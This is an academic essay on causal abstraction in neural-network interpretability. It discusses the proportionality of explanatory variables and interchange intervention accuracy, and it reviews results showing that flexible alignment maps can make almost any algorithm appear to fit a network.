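The descriptions differ in the kinds of needless detail they include. *Surplus values* are distinctions within a variable that change nothing, such as the one between "first larger" and "second larger". *Surplus parts* are variables or connections that an explanation does not need. The network's second hidden layer is an example if we only want to know that the network compares the results of two comparisons. Another is a variable for a neuron with no outgoing connections. An algorithm that includes such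 a variable predicts that swapping its value will change nothing, which is always correct, so IIA does not require each variable to make a difference.

*Surplus mapping* is complexity hidden in the alignment map. With three-valued variables, the map only renames the activation patterns, and C's mechanism needs nine rows to cover every combination. Removing the surplus values leaves two-valued variables and only four rows, because the map now merges (1, 0) with (0, 1). This moves a little of the computation from the algorithm into the map. The change is harmless here, since the map only checks whether two activations are equal, but a map can do much more of the computation than that.

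Whether surplus values are a fault is debatable. Fang and Zhang think the coarser variable is better because claims about it are more informative. They prove that "whether the target is red makes the difference" entails the corresponding claim about the three-valued colour variable, but not vice versa. This is a good argument about bare claims of the form "X causes Y", but it does not refute the permissive reading, since we can already see from an algorithm's mechanisms which differences matter. In *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, Blanchard (2020) doubts that we should stop preferring "red" to a variable with a value for every shade, but gives no argument for this.

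### Scarlet or cyan

A stricter standard also has to exclude variables that cover too little. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, describes a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon Sophie pecks at scarlet but not at cyan, so each value determines a different effect and neither is surplus. Yet this variable seems to give a worse explanation of her pecking than "red or not red" does.

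Franklin-Hall's recipe works for any event that has a cause. It constructs a variable whose two values are the exact state the cause was in and any other exact state in which the event would not have happened. If a pigeon pecks whenever a weight of at least 20 grams is on its back, and the actual weight was 30 grams, the two values could be 30 grams and 10 grams.

The rule from causal feature learning cannot rank the two colour variables, because it compares ways of dividing up the same space and "scarlet or cyan" leaves out most colours. Fang and Zhang's definition can rank them, because scarlet necessitates red and cyan necessitates not red, so "scarlet or cyan" refines "red or not red". The coarser variable is enough to determine pecking, so the finer one is not proportional.

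Blanchard reaches the same verdict because he takes the purpose of explanation to be identifying interventions that would have changed the outcome. The "red or not red" explanation contains everything in the scarlet-or-cyan explanation, including the change to cyan, since cyan is not red. It also implies that any other non-red colour would have stopped the peck and that a different shade of red would not have.

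A network can have such a variable too. An alignment map may leave some activation patterns undefined, so suppose we define B₁ only for (0, 0) and (1, 0). The test then excludes the quarter of inputs whose first pair is 0, 1. IIA stays at 100% because it counts only interventions that the map can translate. Blanchard's reply works well against this variable, because the full B₁ makes every prediction the partial one does and also covers the missing inputs. The fault would be easy to see if researchers reported how many activation patterns their map covers.

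### When the coarsest variable is the answer

The strict reading has a more serious problem when we apply it to a whole hidden layer. On ordinary inputs, the first hidden layer of the pair-matching network has nine possible states. Five lead to "match" (one where both pairs are "same" and four where both are "different"), and the other four lead to "no match". Grouping the states by their effects produces a variable whose two values are the network's two answers. The algorithm then copies this variable to the output and no longer contains B₁ and B₂.

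The algorithm's IIA is 100%, because a network that receives another input's entire hidden layer must give that input's answer. In this extreme case of surplus mapping, the alignment map has to compare the activations within each pair and then compare the results, which is the computation the algorithm should have described. The same happens if we start from the 16 inputs, eight of which lead to each answer. Chalupka and colleagues require the values of a visual cause to correspond one to one with the behaviour's probabilities, so the visual cause of a deterministic classifier's label is the label itself.

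Franklin-Hall objects to proportionality on similar grounds. Suppose we exclude "scarlet or cyan" by requiring a variable to cover every way the effect could come about. The pigeon would also peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum. So the best variable would have two values, "red target, food, tickling or stimulation" and "none of these". An ecologist who blames a fall in the rabbit population on foxes would likewise have to cite "foxes, flood, hunters, influenza or earthquake". Franklin-Hall writes that such explanations induce "a kind of explanatory hypoxia", because they specify so little about what actually happened.

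She also considers whether preferring causal relationships that hold under many background conditions would help. The lumped variable seems worse by this standard, since each of its causes needs different conditions, such as good light for the red target. But we can add the conditions to the variable, so that one value covers every complete circumstance in which the pigeon pecks. The whole-layer variable has the same form, with one value that covers every state leading to "match". That value explains little about the answer because it is defined by the answer, just as opium's "sleep-inducing power" is defined by the sleepiness it is supposed to explain.

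Woodward replies that lumping confuses different variables with different values of one variable. Red and not red are values of one variable because a target cannot be both. Colour and tickling are distinct variables because an experimenter can change the target's colour and separately decide whether to tickle the pigeon. Lumping them together loses information. A blindfold would disable the effect of the red target but not the effect of tickling, and the lumped variable cannot represent this.

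On the same grounds, B₁ and B₂ should stay separate, because we can swap the first pair's activations without changing the second's. The whole-layer variable cannot represent that swap. This loss doesn't lower IIA, because the alignment map no longer translates the swap and the test therefore omits it. Woodward's rule is thus a requirement in addition to fidelity.

The converse case appears in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), where the low-level model is a 100-by-100 grid of pixels. One high-level variable counts the black pixels in the upper half, and another counts those in the left half. The halves overlap, and in this model we can only intervene on the two counts together. A single variable that counts the black pixels in the two halves combined gives a better-behaved abstraction, so merging the two counts is right here.

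Woodward's rule is less helpful inside a network than for the pigeon, because anyone with the weights can change every unit separately. Taken literally, it would keep h₁ and h₂ separate too, leaving us with the network itself. Woodward's condition of conditional irrelevance would let us use B₁ instead, but it also permits the whole-layer variable, since nothing else about the layer affects the answer once we fix that variable.

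One could instead keep variables separate if the network's inputs can vary them independently. The inputs produce all four combinations of B₁ and B₂ but only three of h₁ and h₂, which are never both 1. This rule gives the intended result here, although which variables are right then depends on which inputs we consider.

Blanchard answers the lumping objection differently. He values covering more circumstances only when they are *alternatives*, which exclude each other, as colours do. Food and tickling are compatible with a red target, so adding them to the explanation gains nothing by this standard. The lumped explanation also leaves out the fact that only changing the target's colour would have prevented this peck. It suggests that preventing a tickle might have worked too, though there was no tickle.

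This works if we already have separate variables for colour, food and tickling. But the nine states of a hidden layer are also mutually exclusive. If we start with the layer as a single variable, Blanchard's condition still allows us to merge its states into the two answers. Both his reply and Woodward's require us to decide first which parts of the system count as separate variables, which proportionality does not determine.

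### Is there a single coarsest model?

For one cause and one effect, the coarsest adequate variable is unique. Any adequate variable must keep states with different effects apart, so it either groups states exactly by effect or divides those groups further. The same holds for several variables if we have already assigned the units to cells and we test every combination of activation patterns. Two patterns in a cell count as equivalent only if they have the same effect whatever the patterns in the other cells are, so merging patterns in one cell never interferes with merging patterns in another.

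However, the result depends on how we assign units to cells. If each unit in the first hidden layer has its own cell, there are four two-valued variables and nothing to merge. If each pair is a cell, there are two two-valued variables, and if the whole layer is one cell, there is one.

Fidelity can help choose between assignments. Suppose a researcher groups h₁ with h₃ and h₂ with h₄. Her algorithm records whether the activations in each group are equal, and predicts "match" if the two groups give the same result. This algorithm is as small as the original and gets all 16 inputs right. But replacing one group's activations with those from another input can set h₁ and h₂ both to 1, and the algorithm is then sometimes wrong. Its IIA is 226 out of 256, or about 88%. It would reach 100% only if each of its variables had four values, so the original pairing is better.

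But some rival algorithms pass. One puts g₁ and g₂ from the second hidden layer in one cell and g₃ and g₄ in another. Its variable U records whether exactly one pair is unequal (g₁ + g₂ = 1), and its variable W records whether both pairs are unequal (g₃ + g₄ = 2). It answers "no match" if U is true and W is false, and "match" otherwise.

This is correct for every swap. For example, if U is true in the base and W is true in the source, swapping W gives ReLU(1 − 1.98) = 0, which is "match", as the algorithm predicts. U alone determines the answer on ordinary inputs, but an algorithm with U as its only inner variable would be wrong in 32 of the 256 swaps.

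The network therefore has two faithful algorithms, each with two inner variables, and merging any variable's values would lower IIA. The algorithms describe different stages of the same computation, so they don't conflict, and a longer algorithm could include both. But the strict reading does not determine which of the three to give as the explanation.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* makes the more general point that interpretations cannot be unique, because changing the variables or the alignment map produces new ones. It also defines a measure of abstraction called *interpretive compression*, which is the greatest distance between any two networks that implement the same interpretation. Compression is zero if the interpretation is the network itself and only one alignment is allowed. It is greatest for a one-variable model with unrestricted alignments.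 The measure places an interpretation between these extremes, but it does not determine where an explanation should be.

The choice is harder when a cause has several effects. *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* returns to the picture that falls if it weighs more than 20 pounds, and supposes that its owner also wants to know whether he can lift it. If he can lift up to 50 pounds, a variable that only records whether the picture weighs more than 20 pounds is too coarse to explain whether he can lift it, and one that only records whether it weighs more than 50 is too coarse to explain whether it falls. The coarsest variable that is enough for both has three values. Woodward concludes that we should probably apply proportionality to groups of variables instead of to single causes and effects. In an algorithm, the right level of detail for B₁ would then depend on which later variables we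 include and which outputs we want to explain.

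## The view that the right grain depends on what the explanation is for

If the right level of detail for B₁ depends on which outputs we want to explain, no score computed from the network and the algorithm alone can determine it. Someone also has to specify what the explanation is for, because a variable that is too coarse for one purpose may be needlessly fine for another. How serious a problem this is for formal measures depends partly on what is wrong with a disproportionate explanation.

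### Truth, explanatory worth and what is apt to say

In an example from Donald Davidson, a bolt snaps suddenly and a bridge collapses. Suppose the bridge would also have collapsed if the bolt had snapped gradually. Rubenstein (2024), in *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, distinguishes three accounts of what is wrong with the claim that the bolt's snapping *suddenly* caused the collapse.

- On the *metaphysical* construal, the claim is false.
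- On the *epistemic* construal, it is true but explains the collapse less well than the bolt's snapping does.
- On the *pragmatic* construal, it may be both true and explanatory, but it is misleading to say, because listeners will assume that the suddenness mattered.

The three construals have different consequences for a metric such as IIA. If proportionality is a condition on truth, then in the three-valued version of the pair-matching circuit it is false that "first larger" caused the answer. On this construal, the circuit has an IIA of 100% even though the causal claim is false, and a better metric would detect surplus values. It would need only the network and the algorithm to do this, because the truth of the claim doesn't depend on who is asking.

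On the epistemic construal, IIA can be a good test of truth, but explanatory worth needs a separate measure. Woodward (2021) adopts this construal in Chapter 8 of *Causation with a Human Face*.

On the pragmatic view, no metric for algorithms would help, because the fault is in how someone reports the algorithm. A researcher could fix this by presenting the three-valued circuit and adding that the direction of the difference doesn't affect the answer.

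The view that the right grain depends on purpose is best understood as a version of the epistemic construal. On this view, a needlessly detailed explanation can be true, but its worth depends on what someone wants to do with it.

### What a distinction is worth

Kinney and Lombrozo argue in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* that people often have good reason to choose a coarse variable even when it loses information about the effect. Suppose one brand of cigarettes is slightly more carcinogenic than the rest. Woodward's condition (P*) favours a variable that records the brand. But someone who has decided to avoid lung cancer by not smoking at all has no use for that variable.

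Kinney's earlier work measures this by how much a person would pay to learn a variable's value before deciding what to do. For example, a doctor might order a scan for any patient whose risk of lung cancer is above 5%. The risk is 1% for non-smokers, 15% for smokers of most brands and 16% for smokers of the worst brand. Learning whether a patient smokes changes the doctor's decision, but learning the brand never does, so the doctor should pay nothing for it. A regulator who bans any brand with a risk above 15.5% should pay for that information. The doctor and the regulator therefore need different variables, even though the causal facts are the same for both.

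Woodward replies that in his own examples, such as the gas, the coarse variable loses practically no information about the effect, so we can justify using it without appealing to anyone's interests. He accepts that when a coarse variable does lose information, people balance proportionality against other goals, such as finding a generalisation that applies in more situations, or saving time and memory. He doubts that there is one objectively correct balance.

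For both the two-valued B₁ and the gas, purposes matter only because someone has to choose which effect to explain. They matter more if the algorithm and the network sometimes disagree, or if we want to know about untested inputs.

### Implementing an algorithm and being explained by it

Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, distinguish between whether a network implements an algorithm and whether the algorithm explains what the network does. Implementation requires only a faithful mapping between the network and the algorithm. They deliberately keep this requirement weak, although almost every network would implement almost every algorithm for its task if there were no restrictions on the mapping.

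They think we could hardly ask for more than a faithful mapping if we only wanted to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs for one network at one time. But we almost always want more. We observe a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know about the rest. We may also want to know what the system will do after further training. And most tasks are open-ended, so nobody can list every case in advance.

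Their example is a child who can do the pair-matching task with one pair of shapes and one pair of faces. Suppose we explain this by saying the child uses the circuit with B₁ and B₂. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the explanation predicts that the child will still succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, we should conclude that the state we called B₂ represented at most sameness of faces, not sameness in general.

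The hand-built network passes a test of this kind. Its original inputs were all 0 or 1, but we can give it 5, 2, 9, 4. The differences within the pairs are 3 and 5, so the output is ReLU(2 − 0.99 × 8) = 0, which means "match", as the circuit predicts. The 16-row input-output table is just as faithful on the original inputs, but it makes no prediction here because it has no row for this input.

The circuit's success depends on how we write the alignment map. The rule "equal activations mean *same*" covers the new activations (3, 0), but a list of the original three patterns would not. Geiger and colleagues similarly argue, more generally, that an algorithm will be a good guide to new inputs only if the system itself sorts them into the algorithm's values, which is unlikely if the mapping has little to do with how the system works.

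### A network that makes one mistake

Geiger and colleagues also argue that a less faithful algorithm may explain more. They consider a network that the pair-matching circuit describes almost perfectly. Suppose, for example, that the inputs are digits from 0 to 9 and the network makes one mistake. When the second pair is 7, 1, the network enters the state it normally has when the two digits are equal.

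M is the original circuit, and M\* is the same circuit with an exception in the rule for B₂, so that 7, 1 also counts as "same". If all pairs are equally likely, M\* has an IIA of 100% and M has 99%, because M is wrong whenever the second pair's activations come from 7, 1. Strictly speaking, the network implements M\* and not M.

According to M, the state means "same" and the digits 7 and 1 are different, so the network has misrepresented them, which explains why its answer is wrong. But according to M\*, nothing has gone wrong inside the network, because 7, 1 is one of the pairs that B₂ is supposed to group with equal digits. Geiger and colleagues follow a common view in philosophy that a state represents something only if it could also misrepresent it. If we always choose an algorithm that copies the network's errors, we can no longer distinguish representing from misrepresenting.

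They tentatively suggest two further reasons for preferring M. If the network is part of a larger system that detects and corrects wrong answers, M describes what the network is moving towards. In general, simpler algorithms may also be better guides to new behaviour.

A defender of M\* can reasonably reply that comparing its rule for B₂ with the correct rule for the task reveals the mistake too. M\* also correctly predicts what the network will do the next time it receives 7, 1, and M gets this wrong. So M\* is better for predicting the network as it is now, and M is better for predicting it after correction, which supports the view that the choice depends on the purpose. This is weaker support for coarse variables, because B₂ has two values in both algorithms and M only leaves out an exception in a mechanism. Formal distances can measure how far M is from the network, but they can't determine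 whether the loss of accuracy is acceptable.

### Predicting a language model's errors

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether knowing a model's internal variables helps predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, on five tasks, with high-level algorithms from earlier research. One task is to decide whether an item's price lies between two bounds. For each task, they created two unfamiliar settings by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the currency, the language or the spelling. They tried to predict which of the model's answers would be correct.

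Their most successful method, *counterfactual simulation*, uses interchange interventions.

1. On familiar inputs, find the directions in the model's activations that carry one of the algorithm's variables.
2. Run the model on the new input and record its activations along those directions.
3. Transplant them into runs on several familiar inputs that the model answered correctly, and check how often the output is what the algorithm predicts.

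If the model computed the variable correctly for the new input, the transplanted value should also work in these other runs. If it doesn't, the model is probably not using the algorithm on that input, and its answer is less likely to be right.

The comparison methods included the model's confidence in its answer and *probes*, which are small classifiers trained to predict from the model's activations whether its answer is correct. Huang and colleagues scored each method by how often it ranked a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5. These are the results for the price task when they replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign.

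| Method | Dollars (familiar) | Lira (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Probe on the algorithm's variables | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The probes did best with dollars, but with lira they lost most of their advantage over guessing. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings and improved the average score across all ten by 13.84% over earlier methods. On familiar multiple-choice exam questions, it did slightly worse than using the model's confidence. These questions cover many subjects, and the algorithm describes only their shared format.

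Huang and colleagues also compared these scores with IIA. Locations with a higher IIA generally gave better predictions, but this stopped being true as IIA approached 100%. Some locations in early layers had a high IIA but predicted poorly, probably because the model computes the variable there whether or not it answers correctly. They suggest that if two locations have a similar IIA, we might prefer the one that predicts better.

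So prediction can distinguish between explanations that IIA cannot. However, the experiment compared different locations for the same variable, not coarser and finer versions of it, so it is only indirect evidence about grain. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), which covers 13 language models, is also only indirect evidence. It finds the units that a model uses for arithmetic in digits, then uses their overlap with the units for arithmetic in English, Spanish or Italian to predict whether the model will answer correctly in words.

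### Which new inputs?

Prediction on new inputs can guide only some choices of grain, though it looks like an objective way to make them. In the pair-matching network, it favours the circuit over the 16-row table, but it doesn't favour two values for B₁ over three, because the two-value and three-value versions make the same predictions about every new input.

Both circuits can also fail when the numbers are large enough. When both pairs differ, the network gives the wrong answer if one difference is more than 199 times the other. With inputs 200, 0, 1, 0, the differences are 200 and 1, and the output is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, which means "no match", but both circuits predict "match". For whole numbers from 0 to 199, knowing whether each pair differs is enough to determine the network's answer. For larger numbers, we also need a variable that records the size of the difference. The right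 grain therefore depends on which numbers we care about, which the weights don't determine.

The three-valued circuit could even be better for predicting the effects of training. Suppose we want to know whether the network could easily learn to report which member of the first pair is larger. The three-valued B₁ shows that the first hidden layer already contains this information, which the two-valued B₁ omits. The information could help us predict what the network will learn, even though it makes no difference to the present output.

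Li, Tan and colleagues (*Bucketing the Good Apples*, 2026) found a similar dependence on inputs in a trained network. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a logic task whose answer is "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", where each of the three is true half the time. At one location, a single variable for the whole answer had an IIA of about 78%. They then linked each pair of inputs if swaps in both directions gave the predicted result, and searched for a large group with at least 98% of its pairs linked.

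The group Li and colleagues found consisted mostly of inputs where "o₁ and o₂" is false. On these inputs the answer is the same as o₃, so activations that carry only o₃ look as though they carry the whole answer. If the location carried only o₃, a swap would fail when o₃ is false in the source and the two inputs differ on "o₁ and o₂", which has probability ½ × 2 × ¼ × ¾ = 3/16. That gives an IIA of 81%, close to what they measured, which supports this diagnosis. The single variable is enough for someone who only cares about the three quarters of inputs where "o₁ and o₂" is false, but explaining all the inputs requires a separate variable for "o₁ and o₂", which they go on to add.

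Huang and colleagues also had to choose their inputs. They changed only features that they considered irrelevant to the task, and selected changes that noticeably reduced the model's accuracy. Relevance depends on the task, since replacing dollars with lira doesn't matter for comparing numbers but does for deciding whether something is cheap. Once they had chosen the inputs, though, which method predicted best was a matter of fact. Judging methods by their predictions means choosing inputs instead of variables. This is some progress, because people who disagree about which variables are natural may still agree about which inputs a model will have to handle.

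### Are causal variables subjective?

A more radical argument is that the choice of variables is subjective whatever method we use, because causal analysis can begin only after someone has defined them. Epidemiologists make this point about whether obesity causes death. The question has no definite answer until we say how we would change people's weight, because surgery, exercise and illness have different effects. A claim that part of a language model makes it truthful is similarly indefinite until someone defines truthfulness.

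Methods that find variables automatically still depend on subjective choices. Researchers choose the data, the representation and the assumptions, and they usually judge the results by whether examples make sense to them. If this is right, no formal measure could replace this judgment, and researchers should publish how they defined and labelled their variables so that others can check samples and disagree.

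Joshi, Mueller and colleagues give the best reply in *Position* (2026). They agree that human judgement has to enter somewhere, and that what we can discover depends on what we can do to a system. For example, a magnetised iron filing looks and weighs the same as an unmagnetised one, so we need a magnet to tell them apart. But they ask researchers to state exactly what quantity they want to know, which interventions they can perform and what they are assuming. The evidence, rather than opinion, then narrows the answer to an *equivalence class*, a set of hypotheses that the available tests cannot distinguish.

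Joshi and colleagues allow the acceptable amount of ambiguity to vary with the task. Someone who wants to sort inputs into two classes can use mixtures of the real variables, as long as a straight boundary still separates the classes, but editing a single piece of knowledge requires isolating its variable. But they argue that success on a test task supports a broader claim only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also pass the test but fail elsewhere.

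This view is a good answer to the charge that variables are arbitrary. Suppose we want to explain the pair-matching network's answer on whole numbers up to 199, with one cell for each pair. It is then a fact that the coarsest adequate B₁ has two values. Someone interested in larger numbers needs a different variable, but the two results don't conflict.

The reply doesn't imply that we should use the coarsest variable, however. No swap distinguishes the two-valued circuit from the three-valued one, so both are in the same equivalence class, and choosing between them requires another rule. Researchers also often leave their question vague. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could interpret about half of the claims as stronger than the method had established. In most of the papers, the researchers did not state explicitly which causal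 quantity they were trying to measure, so readers would often have to guess the purpose of the variables before judging whether their grain suited it.

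## Whether fidelity means anything when any mapping is allowed

Knowing what an explanation is for doesn't help much if every algorithm passes the test. Whether IIA can rule out any algorithm depends on the alignment map, which researchers are largely free to choose. In the hand-built pair-matching network, the map depended only on whether two activations were equal. Trained networks need more elaborate maps, and if a map can be arbitrarily elaborate, we may learn very little about the network from a perfect score.

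### Learning a change of coordinates

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and has to determine whether both are 1. Its two hidden units rotate the inputs by 20 degrees:

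h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, and a positive output means "both". The network is right on all four inputs. The obvious algorithm for the task has one variable that copies x₁ and another that copies x₂.

Suppose we align the first variable with h₁, and use 0, 1 as the base input and 1, 1 as the source. The swap changes the algorithm's first variable to 1, so the algorithm predicts "both". In the network, h₁ rises from −0.34 to 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94. The network outputs −0.26, which means "not both". The mismatch comes only from our choice of coordinates. If we rotate the hidden layer back by 20 degrees, its coordinates are x₁ and x₂ again, and every swap gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

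In a larger network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds one by training:

1. Choose a layer, and decide how many coordinates each of the algorithm's variables will get.
2. Start with an arbitrary rotation. Run the network on a base and a source input and rotate both sets of activations. Replace the base's coordinates for one variable with the source's, rotate back, and let the network finish its run.
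3. Compare the network's answer with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the error. The network's own weights stay fixed.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs, then measure IIA on new pairs.

DAS found a rotation with an IIA of 100% for a network trained on the pair-matching task, although the researchers could not find an alignment that good using groups of units. Researchers still use the method. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, applies a version of it to the language model Llama, learning only the few directions that carry a variable.

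In a second experiment, which bears directly on the level of detail, Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs from it by a single word. DAS gave an IIA of 100% for an algorithm with a yes-or-no variable for whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". But they could split the representation of this variable into two, one for each word. Swapping in both words also swaps in the relation between them, so the yes-or-no variable passes the test even though the network still represents the individual words at that point. They could not split the "same" variables in the pair-matching network this way, so that network had reduced each pair to a relation.

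### When the map does the work

A change of coordinates can also make an unused variable look like a cause. Geiger and colleagues' paper on computational explanation describes a circuit with the usual four inputs. D₁ is 1 if the first two inputs are the same, but nothing depends on it. D₂ computes the answer directly from the four inputs, and the output C copies D₂.

Now let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be 1 if D₁ equals D₂ and 0 otherwise. This map loses no information, because we can work out D₂ from B₁ and B₂. With inputs 1, 1, 1, 0, D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, so B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0. Suppose we change B₁ to 0, using a source whose first pair differs, and leave B₂ at 0. D₁ becomes 0, and D₂ must become 1 because B₂ is 0 only when D₁ and D₂ differ. The output is then "match", as the original pair-matching circuit predicts.

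IIA is 100% even though changing D₁ alone would not have affected the answer. The map produced the effect by also changing D₂. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement under matching interventions does not establish where in the network each high-level variable is.

### A map for any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that such maps are available almost everywhere. Their theorem has five assumptions.

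- **Countable inputs.** One could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of text and of digital images.
- **No lost information.** Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer. They prove that transformers, the usual design for language models, have this property with probability 1 before training.
- **Reachable answers.** In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activations that leads to it.
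- **Enough room.** The network has a unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in a suitable order, and at least one spare unit in each layer.
- **Correct answers.** The network solves the task.

If these hold, any algorithm that solves the same task has an alignment with the network that gives an IIA of 100%.

A rival to the pair-matching circuit shows how the proof works. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, the pairs match exactly when the number of 1s is even. We therefore get the same answers if we compare A₁ with A₃ and A₂ with A₄, then check whether the two results agree. Suppose a network solves the task in the original way but has a hidden layer that preserves all the information in its inputs. We can still build a map for the rival:

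1. Use three new coordinates, one for each of the rival's variables and one left over. Write a code number for the *whole input* in each. There are more real numbers than inputs, so a single coordinate has room for this. The first coordinate now settles whether A₁ equals A₃, because it settles everything.
2. Take 0, 0, 0, 0 as the base and 0, 0, 1, 1 as the source, and swap the first coordinate. The result combines the source's code with two copies of the base's. No input produces this combination, so we are free to decide which activations it stands for.
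3. Work out the rival's prediction. A₁ and A₃ differ in the source, and A₂ and A₄ are equal in the base, so the prediction is "no match". Choose some activations that no input produces and that lead the network to answer "no match", and let the combination stand for them.
4. Do the same for every other combination, using different activations each time. There are always enough, because each answer has uncountably many patterns of activations that lead to it and the inputs yield only countably many combinations.

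The network's answers then agree with the rival's predictions because we put those predictions into the map. Three coordinates with 16 codes each have 4,096 combinations, and ordinary inputs produce 16 of them. The rival has only two variables with two values each, but its map needs specially chosen entries for the other 4,080 combinations.

The hand-built network violates the second assumption. Its first hidden layer has the same activations for 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1, so no map on that layer can recover whether A₁ equals A₃, and the rival algorithm fails. Discarding information limits which algorithms fit a network, but trained networks may discard very little. Sutter and colleagues ran 1.28 million random inputs through a trained pair-matching network, repeated this with ten random seeds, and found no two inputs that produced the same activations.

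The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised a similar problem. They argued that if implementing a program requires only some mapping from physical states to computational states, then almost anything implements almost any program. Searle's example was a wall that runs a word processor. Their arguments treated the state of the whole system as a single unit and placed few constraints on the mapping. David Chalmers replied that the system must have separate parts whose causal relations mirror those between the parts of the program. Geiger and colleagues point out that the new theorem is stronger because causal abstraction already includes Chalmers's requirement. We can change one of the rival's variables while holding the other fixed, and the network still responds as predicted.

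### Perfect scores on untrained networks

A map could exist in principle and still be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues trained three kinds. For the *identity* map, they left the units as they were and searched for the best way to group them. The *linear* map is an orthogonal matrix, as in DAS. The *non-linear* map is a reversible neural network, which can also run backwards. Adding layers or making them wider makes it more powerful.

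They began with a version of the pair-matching task in which each item is a list of four numbers. The trained network had three hidden layers of 16 units and was over 99% accurate. They trained the maps on 1.28 million interventions and tested them on 10,000 new ones. When the maps were linear, the IIA of the pair-matching algorithm was much lower in the third layer than in the first two, which seemed to show where the network kept the results of its two comparisons. When the maps were reversible networks, IIA was close to 100% in every layer, so this pattern disappeared. On a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task, the most powerful map still had an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

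With all three kinds of map, IIA stayed at about 50% for one algorithm, which copies the first item into a middle variable and then computes the answer in one step. When the researchers cut the training set to 1,000 examples, the reversible network reached over 99% on those examples, so it was probably too small to fit the full set. The required maps were strikingly hard to learn only for this algorithm, although Geiger and colleagues take the experiments to show that such maps are strikingly hard to learn in general.

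The second task used Pythia, a family of language models. If Juana and Kristi find a mango, "Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested four models. The two with 160 million and 410 million parameters learn this task, but the two with 31 million and 70 million do not. With random weights, all four aligned perfectly with the algorithm under a non-linear map. The two smaller models fitted it less well after training, possibly because their activations had become less varied.

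They also followed the largest model through its training. The model began to solve the task at around step 3,000, but with an eight-layer reversible network as the map, IIA was near-perfect from the start. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later. The linear map improved roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end. Training therefore reduced how complex the map had to be, but it did not create the alignment, since a powerful enough map gave one at any stage.

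This is a reason to take fidelity under a simple map more seriously. The researchers share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes had an IIA higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map can partly learn the task.

### Detail that moves into the map

In a further experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained the network to use a particular algorithm, so they knew which one it used. The input is three pairs of items. P, Q and R are true when the two items in the first, second and third pair, respectively, are equal. The answer is "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", which is logically the same as "Q and (P or R)". One algorithm has variables for "P and Q" and "Q and R", and the other has variables for "Q" and "P or R". These are the results in the layer where they had trained the network to encode the variables.

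| Algorithm the network uses | Algorithm tested | IIA, linear map | IIA, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | The same | About 100% | About 100% |
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | Q and (P or R) | About 75% | Nearly 100% |
| Q and (P or R) | The same | About 100% | About 100% |
| Q and (P or R) | (P and Q) or (Q and R) | About 65% | About 100% |

The linear map identified the right algorithm both times, and the non-linear map could barely tell the two apart.

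This matters for grain mainly because the size of an algorithm is a poor guide to the size of the explanation. A coarse algorithm can look simple because someone has moved the detail into the map, as with the rival circuit and its 4,080 entries. The extra detail in the map doesn't lower the IIA score.

Unrestricted maps also remove a safeguard against variables that are too coarse. Merging too many values normally lowers IIA, as it did in the network that outputs the larger of two numbers. But in a network that meets the theorem's assumptions, we can choose a map under which every swap has the effect the coarse algorithm predicts. If we then compare algorithms only on their fidelity and number of variables, we will always pick the coarsest. A fair comparison must use the same kind of map for every algorithm or also count the map's complexity, for instance in bits or in steps of a proof.

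### Are linear maps safe?

The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. This restriction fits how networks compute, since each layer starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs and can therefore easily use information that a linear map can find. In the experiments above, linear maps also did much better at separating trained networks from untrained ones and right algorithms from wrong ones.

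One drawback is that linear maps could miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues give the example of small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store a symbol in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the vector's length. They know of no non-linear example in a large pretrained language model, so this drawback may be small for now.

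Linear maps can also invent variables, which is a more serious problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues generalize from their imaginary neuron for gender and prove that this can happen in any network under fairly mild conditions. One direction in the activations has to separate the inputs by some feature, and another has to control the output. If the inputs form tight enough clusters, a linear map can combine the two directions so that swapping the feature appears to control the output.

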